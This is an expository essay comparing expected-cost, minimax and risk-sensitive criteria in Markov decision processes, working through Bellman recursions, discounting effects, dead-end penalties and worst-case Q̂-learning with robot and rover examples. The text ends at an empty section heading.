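# Expected cost, worst case and the criteria between them in sequential decision making

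## What does a decision criterion decide?

Sequential decision making is the study of how to choose actions one after another when the result of each action depends partly on chance. Examples include a robot crossing rough ground and a shop deciding each week how much stock to order. The same plan can have a low cost on one run and a very high cost on the next, so comparing two plans requires a rule for deciding which spread of possible costs is better. This rule is called a decision criterion, and the usual one picks the plan with the lowest average cost.

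Szepesvári (1998), in *Non-Markovian Policies in Sequential Decision Problems*, began with a case where the usual rule, minimising average cost, worked well. A small wheeled robot called the Khepera had to find a ball, carry it to a stick, and hit the stick so that the ball jumped out of its gripper. It had eight infra-red sensors and a camera that saw a single line of 64 grey pixels. The robot chose among ready-made routines ("macro-actions") such as search and grasp. Each one cost 1 until the robot reached the goal, so a low average cost meant a short run. After a few hours of learning, the robot did about as well as a controller that had taken a couple of days to design. Kalmár, Szepesvári and Lörincz (1998), in *Module-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that the learnt strategy seemed to exploit unforeseen features of the environment.

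Szepesvári then warned against relying on the average everywhere. In a safety-critical task such as controlling a Mars rover, "the average-case optimal policy may be too bold". As an alternative, he named the minimax criterion, which depends only on the worst long-run outcome, and he noted that a continuum of other criteria lies between the two. The paper does not test this warning on a rover or compare it with a cautious robot, but it proves that much of the mathematics behind the Khepera's success still holds when the criterion changes.

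### States, actions, costs and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states X, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(x, a, y) and costs c(x, a, y). Taking action a in state x leads to state y with probability p(x, a, y), and that step costs c(x, a, y). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Kalmár, Szepesvári and Lőrincz (2000), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real robot tasks are infinite in both time and space and only partly observable. They broke the task into subtasks until the remaining decision problem was finite and "approximately" Markovian. Whatever the criterion, a policy that is optimal for this approximation may not be optimal for the real task.

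A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what the controller has observed so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state and never changes. Szepesvári also allowed policies with memory, because a robot that is still learning acts on its whole history.

The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number below 1. A cost that falls t steps ahead counts γ to the power t times its face value, so the total cost of a run is

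$$C = c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away counts for about 35% of its size. Minimizing expected discounted cost can therefore favor a different policy from minimizing the expected number of steps. Szepesvári, who discounted mostly for mathematical convenience, stated that the two would pick out the same policies for the Khepera task. That holds if every policy takes a fixed number of steps, and it is a good approximation for γ close to 1, but it fails in general. Suppose γ = 0.9, each step costs 1, and the choice is between a run of exactly ten steps and an even chance of five steps or sixteen. The ten-step run has a discounted cost of 6.51, while the gamble averages 6.12 even though it takes 10.5 steps on average. Discounted cost favors the gamble and expected steps favor the ten-step run, so the discount factor is part of the criterion.

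### From a distribution to a ranking

Once a policy is fixed, the MDP determines a probability for every possible run, and hence a probability distribution for C rather than a single number. Suppose, in an invented version of the ball task, that the ball is within reach and an immediate grasp works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the ball where it was. Once the ball is in the gripper, two more macro-actions (carry and strike) finish the task. Ignoring discounting, the policy "grasp until it works" costs 3 with probability 0.8, 4 with probability 0.16, 5 with probability 0.032, and so on without limit. A second policy first uses one macro-action to line up the gripper, after which the grasp never fails, so it always costs 4.

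The first policy costs less in 80% of runs, the same in 16% and more in 4%, occasionally much more. Its mean cost is 3.25. The states, probabilities and costs don't determine which policy is better, so two people could agree on every number and still choose differently. Choosing also requires a criterion, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) writes as a function K that assigns one real number to each distribution, so that policies can be ranked. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error, K is the expectation. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) calls this "just one choice of statistical functional".

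The expected-cost criterion, also called risk-neutral, ranks policies by the mean of C. The minimax criterion ranks them by the largest value C can take, however improbable. Intermediate criteria give bad outcomes extra weight but still use the probabilities. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) surveys a family of these, including the entropic risk measure (built on exponentials of the cost) and conditional value at risk (the mean cost over a worst tail of outcomes).

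### The Bellman equation for the average

A ranking is of little use if finding the best policy means listing all of them. For the expected discounted cost there is a short cut. Write v\*(x) for the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state x. Then v\* satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v^*(x) = \min_{a} \sum_{y} p(x,a,y)\,\big[\,c(x,a,y) + \gamma\, v^*(y)\,\big]$$

The bracket holds the cost of the next step plus the discounted cost of acting optimally from the next state. The sum averages the bracket over the possible next states, and the minimum selects the action with the lowest average. The equation relies on the fact that averaging the conditional means, weighted by their probabilities, gives the overall mean. A policy that takes a minimising action in every state is optimal, and it is stationary, so once the model is known, remembering earlier states and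 actions cannot lower the expected cost further.

The unknown v\* sits on both sides. Value iteration deals with this by starting from any guess v, computing the right-hand side for every state, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. One such update for one state is a backup. In the ball task with γ = 0.9, the discounted cost from "ball held" is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and from "gripper lined up" it is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. Suppose the current guess for "ball within reach" is 3. The two actions come out as follows:

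- grasp: 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 3) = 2.908
- line up: 1 + 0.9 × 2.71 = 3.439

The minimum is 2.908, which replaces the 3. The next backup gives 2.891, and the sequence settles at about 2.888.

That it settles, from any starting guess, is the work of the discount factor. Take two guesses u and v that differ by at most d in any state. Their averages over next states also differ by at most d, since averaging cannot enlarge the biggest gap. Multiplying by γ shrinks the gap to at most γd. The step cost is the same on both sides and cancels. Finally, if every entry in one list of action values is within γd of its partner in another list, the two minima are within γd of each other too. Writing T for one full sweep of backups and ‖·‖ for the largest difference over states,

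$$\|Tv - Tu\| \le \gamma\,\|v - u\|$$

A map with this property is a contraction. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, T leaves exactly one function, v\*, unchanged, and repeated sweeps converge to it.

By the same bound, the error after n sweeps is at most γⁿ times the initial error, so cutting it to 1% takes at most 44 sweeps for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99. The guarantee is weaker for the policy derived from the nth guess. Ávila Pires and colleagues quote the standard result that its shortfall is at most 2γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the initial error, which is 200γⁿ times for γ = 0.99. The error can shrink faster than these worst-case bounds. In the ball task, each backup multiplies the error by 0.18 rather than 0.9, because only a fifth of the probability leads back to the same state. The Khepera's most successful learning algorithm also solved the Bellman equation, using estimates of p and c from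 the observed transitions.

Discounting is sufficient for all this but not always necessary. Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, replace contraction with a weaker condition, global stability. Each policy's update must have a unique fixed point, and repeating the update must converge to that point from any start, at any speed. Together with some mild conditions on ordering, this again guarantees an optimal policy, a unique solution and convergence. With γ = 1, "grasp until it works" meets the stability condition, since its update v → 2.6 + 0.2v converges to the 3.25 found earlier. A policy of waiting forever at a cost of 1 per step fails it, because v → 1 + v has no fixed point.

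### Replacing the average

The convergence argument used very little about averages. It needed only that averaging does not widen the largest gap between two guesses. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, built a general theory on this observation. Their equation is in rewards; in costs, and with the choice of action left as a minimum, it reads

$$v(x) = \min_{a} \bigoplus_{y} \big[\,c(x,a,y) + \gamma\, v(y)\,\big]$$

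where ⊕ is any operator that condenses the values of the possible next states into one number. Put the probability-weighted average there and the ordinary MDP returns. Put in the maximum over all next states with non-zero probability and the result is a worst-case model that Matthias Heger had proposed in 1994. In the ball task, the same backup for grasping would then give 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 instead of 2.908, and the 0.8 and 0.2 would matter only through not being zero. Littman and Szepesvári let the operator over actions vary as well, which brings in two-player games and robots that must keep exploring at random.

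The condition on ⊕ is that it be a non-expansion. For any two lists of next-state values f and g,

$$\Big|\bigoplus_y f(y) - \bigoplus_y g(y)\Big| \le \max_y |f(y) - g(y)|$$

If this holds and γ < 1, the update is again a contraction, so the generalised equation has exactly one solution and value iteration converges to it. The mean, maximum, minimum, median and midpoint all qualify, as do fixed weighted averages of them. The mode does not qualify, because changing the list (1, 1, 5, 5.1) to (1, 1.1, 5.1, 5.1) moves no entry by more than 0.1 but moves the most frequent value from 1 to 5.1.

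The Boltzmann average also fails. It weights each value x by exp(βx), so it moves from the mean when β is near 0 towards the maximum when β is very large. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) applied it over actions in an MDP with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98. For a range of β the equation had two solutions, and at β = 16.55 a standard learning algorithm moved back and forth between them without converging. The paper also proved that a closely related operator, the logarithm of an average of exponentials, is a non-expansion and avoids these problems, though it too ranges from the mean to the maximum.

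That second form, applied to next states, is the entropic one. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves that the Bellman operator is still a contraction under it whenever the discount factor is below 1. *Contractivity of Bellman Operator in Risk Averse Dynamic Programming with Infinite Horizon* (2022) proves the same for coherent risk measures, which include conditional value at risk, when the measure is applied anew at every step. Szepesvári's 1998 example was a power mean, which approaches the minimax criterion as its exponent grows.

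Szepesvári showed that if the update is also monotone (higher future costs never lower the result) and continuous, the unique solution is the lowest cost over all policies, including those with memory. Uniqueness alone would not guarantee this. If the set of actions is also finite, some stationary policy attains the lowest cost.

"Cost" in that theorem means the number the recursion produces, which need not be the chosen summary of the distribution of C. For example, suppose the summary is the median and three next states are equally likely. The remaining cost is 1, 8 or 9 with equal probability from each of the first two states, and always 1 from the third. The medians are 8, 8 and 1, so a recursion that uses the median in place of the average returns 8. But five of the nine equally likely outcomes cost 1, so the median of the total is 1. Value iteration finds the equation's unique solution,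 but here that solution is not the median cost the designer cared about.

Marthe and colleagues proved that, for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, the only continuous criteria for the total that a Bellman recursion can optimise exactly are the mean and the exponential family, up to rescalings that preserve the ranking. Their theorem does not cover the worst case, which is not continuous because an outcome of tiny probability can change it greatly. The worst case still has a valid recursion, because the maximum of several maxima is the overall maximum. For most other criteria, the current state does not contain enough information to choose the best action. Tracking the full distribution of totals is exact in principle, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the theorem still limits which criteria the recursion can optimise. Ávila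 Pires and colleagues can optimise more criteria by adding a running account of past rewards to the state, so that the policy can depend on those rewards.

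## Why can the lowest expected discounted cost come from a bold policy?

Szepesvári warned that the policy with the best average may be too bold for a Mars rover, but he did not explain why. Part of the boldness comes from averaging, which weights a rare disaster only by its probability. The rest comes from discounting, which caps the cost of losing a machine permanently and also favours plans with uncertain arrival times, even where no disaster is possible. Setting the discount factor γ to 1 would remove both effects of discounting but not the effect of averaging.

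### Averaging

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value "can be treacherous" as a decision criterion. His example, whose numbers García and Fernández (2015) reproduce in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, has three states and two policies, and uses rewards rather than costs. One policy earns 311 + 2γ on average but only 44 + 2γ in its worst run. The other earns 310 + 2γ every time. The 2γ terms cancel, so for any discount factor γ, the first policy earns 1 more than the second on average but 266 less in its worst run. Heger proposed the minimax criterion instead, along with a learning algorithm for it.

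The three-route example, which is invented, has the same structure in costs. A rover can reach its target by one of three routes:

| Route | Usual cost | Rare extra cost | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 1,000 with probability 1% | 20 | 1,010 |
| Ridge | 20 | 100 with probability 1% | 21 | 120 |
| Detour | 30 | none | 30 | 30 |

These are total costs without discounting. The expected-cost criterion picks Direct because its mean is lower by 1. Direct's 1% chance of an extra 1,000 adds 10 to its mean, which cancels the 10 it saves over Ridge on an ordinary run, but Ridge's own small risk adds 1 to Ridge's mean. Replacing Direct's 1% chance of 1,000 with a certain extra cost of 10 would not change the ranking. García and Fernández explain that the criterion is called "risk-neutral" because it neglects the variance and the higher moments of the distribution.

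The arithmetic is correct, and Direct may well be the right choice if the 1,000 stands for a few weeks of delay. But a slightly higher probability of trouble on Direct would reverse the choice. If the true probability were 1.2% instead of 1%, Direct's mean would be 22 and Ridge would have the lower mean. It is hard to tell those two probabilities apart by experiment, because even 10,000 trial drives would leave a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

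### A ceiling on permanent loss

Suppose now that every step costs 1 until the rover reaches its goal, and that the rover can get stuck for good. A stuck rover pays 1 per step forever, which comes to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, never arriving costs 1/(1 − γ) = 10. An ordinary drive of n steps costs (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so a safe drive of 30 steps costs 9.58, only 0.42 less than never arriving.

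Let the rover choose between that safe route and a bold one, which takes 10 steps if it works but leaves the rover stuck from the start with probability p. The expected cost of the bold route is

$$p\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + (1-p)\,\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-(1-p)\,\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

and the safe route costs (1 − γ³⁰)/(1 − γ). The bold route is cheaper when (1 − p)γ¹⁰ is larger than γ³⁰, which means when

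$$p < 1 - \gamma^{20}$$

| γ | Cost of being stuck forever | Cost of 10 steps | Cost of 30 steps | Bold route wins for p up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.51 | 9.58 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.56 | 26.03 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.96 | 29.57 | 2% |

The exponent 20 is the number of steps that the bold route saves. It doesn't matter whether the rover gets stuck at the first step or the ninth, because each step has a cost of 1 either way. With γ = 0.99, which looks close to no discounting, the bold route has an expected cost of 18.6 even with a 10% chance of losing the rover forever, compared with 26.0 for the safe route. Without discounting, the cost of being stuck is infinite, so the safe route has the lower expected cost however small p is.

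*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) describes a standard reduction that helps explain the ceiling on discounted cost. A discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which, after every step, the process ends with probability 1 − γ whatever the controller does. The expected number of steps until it ends is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a stuck rover in the equivalent problem accumulates cost for an average of 100 steps before the process ends.

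Hansen also points out that a policy which cycles forever without reaching the goal can cost less than the best policy that is sure to reach it. This can happen only when step costs are unequal. Suppose standing still costs a rover 0.5 per step and driving costs 1. With γ = 0.9, standing still forever costs 5 and a perfectly safe ten-step drive to the goal costs 6.51, so the optimal policy is never to leave. Changing only the discount factor, to γ = 0.99, raises the cost of standing still to 50, which is more than the cost of the drive, so the rover sets off.

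Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied planning for robots near traps, such as steep slopes outdoors and staircases indoors. They proved that if each action has a cost and there is no discounting, the plan with the best expected value is certain to reach the goal, provided that some plan is. With discounting, this guarantee no longer holds, whether the designer assigns a cost to each action or a reward for reaching the goal.

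*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) gives a similar example. One plan reaches the goal at a cost of 1 half the time and otherwise never reaches it. The other always reaches it, at a cost of 3. If each unit of cost halves the value of arriving, the reckless plan scores ½ × ½ = 0.25 and the reliable plan scores 0.125. Koenig's remedy is to delete, before planning starts, every state from which the goal is out of reach and every action that might lead to such a state. That works when a completely safe plan exists, but it ignores how likely failure is. It would forbid the 10-step route whether p were one in a million or 50%, and where every route carries some risk, it would leave the rover no permitted route.

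Hansen, like Szepesvári, attributes discounting a robot's costs to mathematical convenience, and he sees no better reason for it in many planning problems. Pitis (2019) cautions in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that fixed discounting has proved effective for specific tasks with well-defined objectives, such as games, but nobody has established that it suits general use, for example as a model of human preferences. When someone chooses γ to ensure convergence, that choice also determines, as a side effect, how much losing a rover counts in the expected cost.

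### Gambling on the arrival time

Even if every policy is certain to arrive, discounting can make a policy bolder. Let T be the number of steps until arrival, with each step again costing 1. The expected discounted cost is

$$\frac{1 - E[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma}$$

so the criterion ranks policies by E[γᵀ], and a higher value is better. As T grows, γᵀ falls steeply at first and then flattens out. It is a convex function, and for any convex function the average over a spread of values is at least as large as the value at the average. An uncertain arrival time therefore beats a certain one with the same mean.

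A gamble on arrival time can have a lower expected discounted cost than a certain route with a shorter mean time. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 per step, a coin toss between arriving after 5 steps and after 16 has a lower expected cost than a certain 10 steps. A coin toss between 1 step and 20 has the same mean as the first gamble but an expected cost of only 4.9, and a certain route would have to take 6 steps or fewer to beat it. This is because steps 11 to 20 together add only 2.3 to the cost of arriving late, while arriving early avoids most of the first steps, which are discounted least.

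The effect weakens as γ approaches 1. For γ close to 1, discounting offsets roughly ½(1 − γ) times the variance of T in extra expected steps. The coin toss has a variance of about 90, so at γ = 0.99 discounting offsets about 0.45 of a step. The coin toss takes half a step longer on average than the certain route, so the certain route again has the lower expected discounted cost.

Whether a discount factor counts as "close to 1" depends on the length of a step, however. Koenig describes a robot that can take an open path, which always takes 344 seconds, or try a short cut through a door that is open half the time. The short cut takes 120 seconds if the door is open and 576 if it is closed, so its mean is 348 seconds. He supposes that the value of arriving halves every five minutes, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.998 per second. The open path then has an expected discounted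 value of 0.45. The short cut has 0.51, the same as a journey that always takes about 291 seconds.

Convexity also explains why Szepesvári's claim that the discounted and undiscounted criteria are equivalent for the Khepera task fails in general. Every macro-action costs the same and the run ends at the goal, so discounting never changes how two runs rank, but it can change how policies rank because they are compared by averages over runs. Koenig found that the equivalence also fails, when outcomes are random, for a robot that earns a discounted reward on arrival. This reward ranks policies by E[γᵀ], as unit step costs do.

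How much this matters for a robot like the Khepera is another question, and the answer is probably very little. In the invented ball task, the robot could grasp repeatedly until it succeeded or spend one macro-action on lining up the gripper. Let s be the probability that an unaligned grasp works. Grasping repeatedly takes 2 + 1/s macro-actions on average, against 4 for lining up first, so the expected number of steps favours it when s is above 50%. The discounted criterion compares

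$$\frac{s\gamma}{1-(1-s)\gamma} \quad\text{with}\quad \gamma^2$$

and favours repeated grasping when s is above γ/(1 + γ), which is 47.4% for γ = 0.9. The two criteria disagree only in the narrow band between 47.4% and 50%, and inside it the discounted choice wastes at most 0.11 of a macro-action per run. The gap would be far wider for a robot that might drop the ball somewhere it could never reach.

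A preference for uncertain arrival times is sometimes reasonable. Koenig mentions outdoor rovers that may suffer damage on the way to their destination. If a rover has a 10% chance of breaking down at every step, a drive of T steps succeeds with probability 0.9ᵀ. The coin toss between 1 and 20 steps is then safer than the certain ten-step drive, because it gets the rover there 51% of the time rather than 35%. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) proves a general version for a reward that arrives either one period early or one period late. Under a constant hazard, this lottery is worth more than a reward that is certain to arrive on the average date. So the preference makes sense if γ measures a real danger that is the same per step on every route.

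People choosing for themselves rarely show a consistent preference for uncertain timing. In *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (2020), DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues offered subjects a fixed prize at an uncertain date, with real incentives. Anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must like that kind of uncertainty, but almost all the subjects violated this prediction. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reports that, across five such choices, 2.9% of subjects always took the risky date, 12.4% always avoided it, and the rest did some of each. Choosing prizes is very different from planning a rover's routes, but the finding suggests that a designer who discounts is unlikely to hold the preference for uncertain timing that discounting implies.

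### Many runs, one run and the price of a disaster

Minimising the mean cost is defensible when a plan runs many times and the runs are independent. Good and bad luck then largely cancel, and the policy with the lowest mean will almost certainly have the lowest total cost. Koenig makes this argument from the law of large numbers, but he states it loosely when he writes that the variance of the summed reward approaches zero. The variance of the average reward per run shrinks, while the variance of the sum grows with the number of runs.

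For Direct, the standard deviation of the cost of one run is about 100, five times the mean. Over 1,000 independent runs, the total cost averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,100, or 16% of the average. Somebody responsible for all 1,000 runs can reasonably prefer Direct to Detour, which would cost 30,000. The case for choosing Direct over Ridge is much weaker. Direct's expected advantage over 1,000 runs is 1,000, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 3,200, so Direct has the lower total only about 63% of the time. It would take roughly 27,000 runs to raise that to 95%, and few rovers will ever make that many drives.

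Repetition may not help at all if each run has to succeed by itself. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, give the example of an agent who chooses a lottery every month to supply its food for that month. The food spoils within thirty days, so a surplus in March can't make up for a shortage in April, and the long-run average matters little. Repetition also helps less when the runs aren't independent. Identical rovers with the same weak wheel will tend to fail on the same kind of ground, so a hundred of their runs are much less reassuring than a hundred independent ones.

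A second defence of the expected-cost criterion is that the cost assigned to the disaster was too low. If losing time on Direct means losing the rover, then 1,000 was the wrong number, and the designer should correct the cost and keep the criterion. With an extra cost of L, the mean of Direct is 10 + 0.01L. This exceeds Ridge's 21 once L is above 1,100, so raising the extra cost by a little over a tenth changes the decision. The same correction works for the stuck rover. With γ = 0.99, adding a one-off cost of about 1,560 to the running costs makes a 1% chance of getting stuck outweigh the 20 steps saved. An advantage of this approach is that the Bellman equation and all the standard algorithms stay the same.

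Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, worked out what this repair involves in undiscounted problems. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Sometimes the penalty for reaching one is obvious. A traveller who may miss a concert because of a tight flight connection can weigh the price of the ticket against that of hiring a jet. For climbers on Everest, the penalty for dying may be infinite. Every ascent carries some risk of death, so every policy then has an infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to rank them. For such cases, they propose maximising the probability of reaching the goal and using expected cost only to break ties. They also showed that a finite penalty leads to the same policy once it is high enough.

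A very high penalty therefore changes the criterion in effect. If the rare events on Direct and Ridge were both total losses, the rule would choose Detour whether it cost 30 or 30 million. The designer has to choose a penalty somewhere between the original 1,000 and that extreme. A penalty of L means being willing to accept a certain cost of L/100 to remove a 1% chance of the loss. Raising the penalty for Direct alone never leads to Detour, because Ridge still has a mean cost of 21. The rule chooses Detour only if the penalty for trouble on Ridge also rises above 1,000. Koenig, describing planners that attach a reward to reaching the goal, says that the size of the reward has to be found empirically. In practice, the designer therefore adjusts it until the behaviour looks right, which is difficult when the behaviour in question is a failure in one run out of a hundred.

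The planner must also be able to recognise a disaster in order to charge for it. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) models failures as dead ends and finds them by first solving a separate problem, maximising the probability of reaching the goal. Kolobov and colleagues found a further trap in the bookkeeping. Suppose that a state offers one action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε and a dead end otherwise, and that the action costs ε(D + 1), where D is the penalty for a dead end. The expected cost is

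$$\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon$$

so a state with some hope left ranks below a state with none, and no increase in D changes that. They fixed it by letting the agent give up and pay D whenever going on would cost at least as much. And if the harm builds up from many moderate overruns, there may be no single event to which a penalty could attach.

Discounting makes this repair harder when the loss comes late. For a loss 200 steps ahead to count as 1,100 today, its penalty must be about 8,200 at γ = 0.99 and about 1.6 trillion at γ = 0.9. The second penalty is far too large when a loss is close by. At γ = 0.9 the total discounted cost of delay can't exceed 10, so a rover with that penalty would stand still forever to avoid a one in a hundred billion chance of a loss on its next step. No single penalty is right at both distances. The designer could let the penalty depend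 on the date of the loss, which amounts to undoing the discount for disasters, or choose a γ much closer to 1 and accept slower convergence. Discounting also weakens explicitly risk-averse criteria when they are applied to discounted costs.

The mean is hardest to justify in the case Szepesvári had in mind, a single machine that nobody can replace. Its drives are not independent repetitions, because one loss cancels all the drives that would have followed. At a 1% risk per drive, the chance of surviving 100 drives is 37%. The penalty for a loss therefore has to include the value of everything the rover would still have done, and it should be higher in the first week of the mission than in the last. A planner can set this penalty correctly by treating the whole mission as one decision problem, with the remaining tasks as part of the state, but there is still only one mission, with no others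 to average it against. Koenig lists lunar rover navigation among the tasks where many people would rather avoid a huge loss than do well on average, and Liu, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*, notes that most planners nevertheless have risk-neutral objectives. Under the mean, a 1% chance of losing the mission is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1% of its value. Someone who owns one rover may prefer the certain loss, and utility theory allows for that preference by averaging a curved function of the total cost instead of the cost itself.

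## What does planning for the worst case choose, and at what price?

The minimax criterion minimises the largest possible cost. *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Coraluppi and Marcus, 1998) defines this as the maximum cost over all trajectories (sequences of states and actions) with non-zero probability. A 50% chance of a large cost therefore counts the same as a one-in-a-billion chance.

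In the three-route example, minimax picks Detour, which never costs more than 30 but costs 10 more on average than Direct. Minimax puts no limit on how much the average cost can rise in exchange for a slightly lower worst case. It would still pick Detour if Detour cost 119, which is just under Ridge's worst case and more than five times Ridge's mean, and even if trouble on Ridge happened only once in a billion drives.

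### The recursion

Written out, the Bellman equation with a maximum in place of the average is

$$v(x) = \min_{a}\ \max_{y:\,p(x,a,y)>0} \big[\,c(x,a,y) + \gamma\, v(y)\,\big]$$

The same equation would describe a game in which an opponent sees each action and then picks any next state that is possible.

In the ball task with γ = 0.9, value iteration converges to 3.439 for "ball within reach". This is the cost of lining up the gripper first, whereas grasping first would cost 1 + 0.9 × 3.439 = 4.095. Minimax therefore lines up the gripper, although grasping until it works has the lower expected cost. Repeated grasping has a worst case of 10, the discounted cost of failing forever. Failing forever has probability zero, but any finite run of failures is possible, so the cost can be arbitrarily close to 10.

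This recursion gives one fixed action for each state, so the optimal policy is stationary. Coraluppi and Marcus nevertheless state that, with discounted costs and no final step, there is in general no stationary optimal policy under minimax. Their model allows partial observation, where the controller sees only a signal related to the state, and the statement can hold there. It doesn't hold for minimax when the controller observes the state, as their own equations imply. With the discount written into the costs, the recursion at step k is

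$$h_k(x) = \min_a \big[\,\gamma^k c(x,a) + \max_y h_{k+1}(y)\,\big]$$

where the maximum again runs over the possible next states. Dividing both sides by γ to the power k, and writing v for the rescaled h, gives the earlier recursion with no k in it. This works because multiplying every entry in a list by γ multiplies its maximum by γ too.

Under partial observation, the action with the best worst case can change over time even when the uncertainty about the state stays the same. Suppose a rover can't tell whether it is on sand or rock, and its cost so far is 2 higher if it is on sand. It has one choice left, between action A, which costs 3 on sand and nothing on rock, and action B, which costs nothing on sand and 6 on rock. Discounting shrinks the 3 and the 6 but not the 2 already incurred. With γ = 0.9, if the choice comes at step 1, A is better, with a worst-case total of 2 + 2.7 = 4.7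 against 5.4 for B. At step 4, B is better, with 3.94 against 3.97 for A. If the rover could see the ground, its past cost would be the same for both actions and would drop out of the comparison.

A fixed rule becomes possible again if the controller tracks, for each state it might be in, the worst cost so far divided by γᵗ. Coraluppi and Marcus consider this a simplification because minimising expected cost involves a continuum of probability distributions over hidden states, whereas minimax planning over a fixed number of steps involves only finitely many of these records, though the number can still be huge. To get within 0.01 of the best worst case, with γ = 0.9 and step costs of at most 1, their formula requires planning 66 steps ahead. With two actions and two observations, their upper bound on the number of records grows fourfold at every step, or by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁹ over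 66 steps.

### Learning from the worst result so far

Heger also introduced Q̂-learning, which learns the minimax policy by trial and error. It adapts Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(x, a) estimates the cost of taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards the latest result. The fraction it moves, called the learning rate, has to shrink over time, but slowly enough that later experience still counts.

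Q̂-learning has no learning rate. Written for costs, its update after a step from x to y is

$$\hat Q(x,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{\hat Q(x,a),\ c + \gamma \min_{a'} \hat Q(y,a')\Big\}$$

The learner adds the cost it has just incurred to the discounted value of the action that looks best in the new state. The sum replaces the current entry only if it is higher.

In the ball task with γ = 0.9, suppose the robot has already learnt the cost of finishing from "ball held" (1.9) and from "gripper lined up" (2.71), and its two entries for "ball within reach" start at zero. A successful grasp raises the entry for grasping to 2.71, and lining up once raises the other entry to 3.439. Grasping now looks better, so the robot keeps grasping, and further successes change nothing. The first failure raises the entry for grasping to 1 + 0.9 × 2.71 = 3.439, which ties with lining up. If the robot grasps again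 and fails, the entry rises to 4.095, and lining up is better from then on because later successful grasps never lower the entry.

The entries must start optimistically, which for costs means at or below their true values. Zero will do if no cost is negative. Each new result then combines a cost that can really occur with a next-state value that is at most the true one, so no entry can exceed the true worst case. The entries therefore rise and level off. If the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, it will eventually meet every possible next state repeatedly, and the entries can level off only at the solution of the minimax recursion. This argument assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded costs and γ below 1. Littman and Szepesvári proved convergence for a more general version of the algorithm.

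The guarantee concerns the long run, and learning can be dangerous in the meantime. Suppose a learner starts with a table of zeros for the three routes and always takes the route with the lowest entry. After one uneventful drive on each, the entries are 10, 20 and 30. It then drives Direct until the first accident, which takes about 100 drives on average, and the entry jumps to 1,010. Next it drives Ridge until something goes wrong there, after roughly another 100 drives, and then it settles on Detour. The learner has had one accident of each kind, even though its criterion was chosen for caution. García and Fernández point out more generally that a learner without outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. If the accident on Direct destroys the rover, the learning has to take place in a simulator that includes the accident.

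Because an entry can only rise, it stays too high permanently if a faulty sensor reports even one crash that never happened. Ordinary Q-learning would gradually average the error away.

Learning a model first and then planning with it has a related difficulty. Littman and Szepesvári note that, for the worst case, the learner must correctly identify which transitions are possible, and that convergence of the estimated probabilities is not enough. Their simple solution is to give probability zero to any transition the learner has never seen. The common practice of adding a small count to every transition, so that no estimate is zero, does little harm when planning for expected cost, but under minimax it would make every state in the model reachable from every other, and the plan would guard against jumps that can't happen.

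In large problems a table is impractical, and a neural network or some other approximation has to replace it. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended the existing analysis of how much performance such errors cost from the average to the worst case. A simple bound of this kind takes only a few lines. If every entry is within ε of its true value, the action that looks best can be at most 2ε worse than the one that is best. The controller may make such a mistake at every step, so its worst-case cost exceeds the optimum by at most

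$$2\varepsilon + \gamma\, 2\varepsilon + \gamma^2\, 2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The same argument and bound apply to expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and errors of up to 1, the excess is at most 200. Errors in a Q̂-learning table always make the entries too low, which halves the bound to 100. But this bound does not apply before the first accident, because until then the entry for Direct is too low by 1,000.

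### Jumping off the cliff

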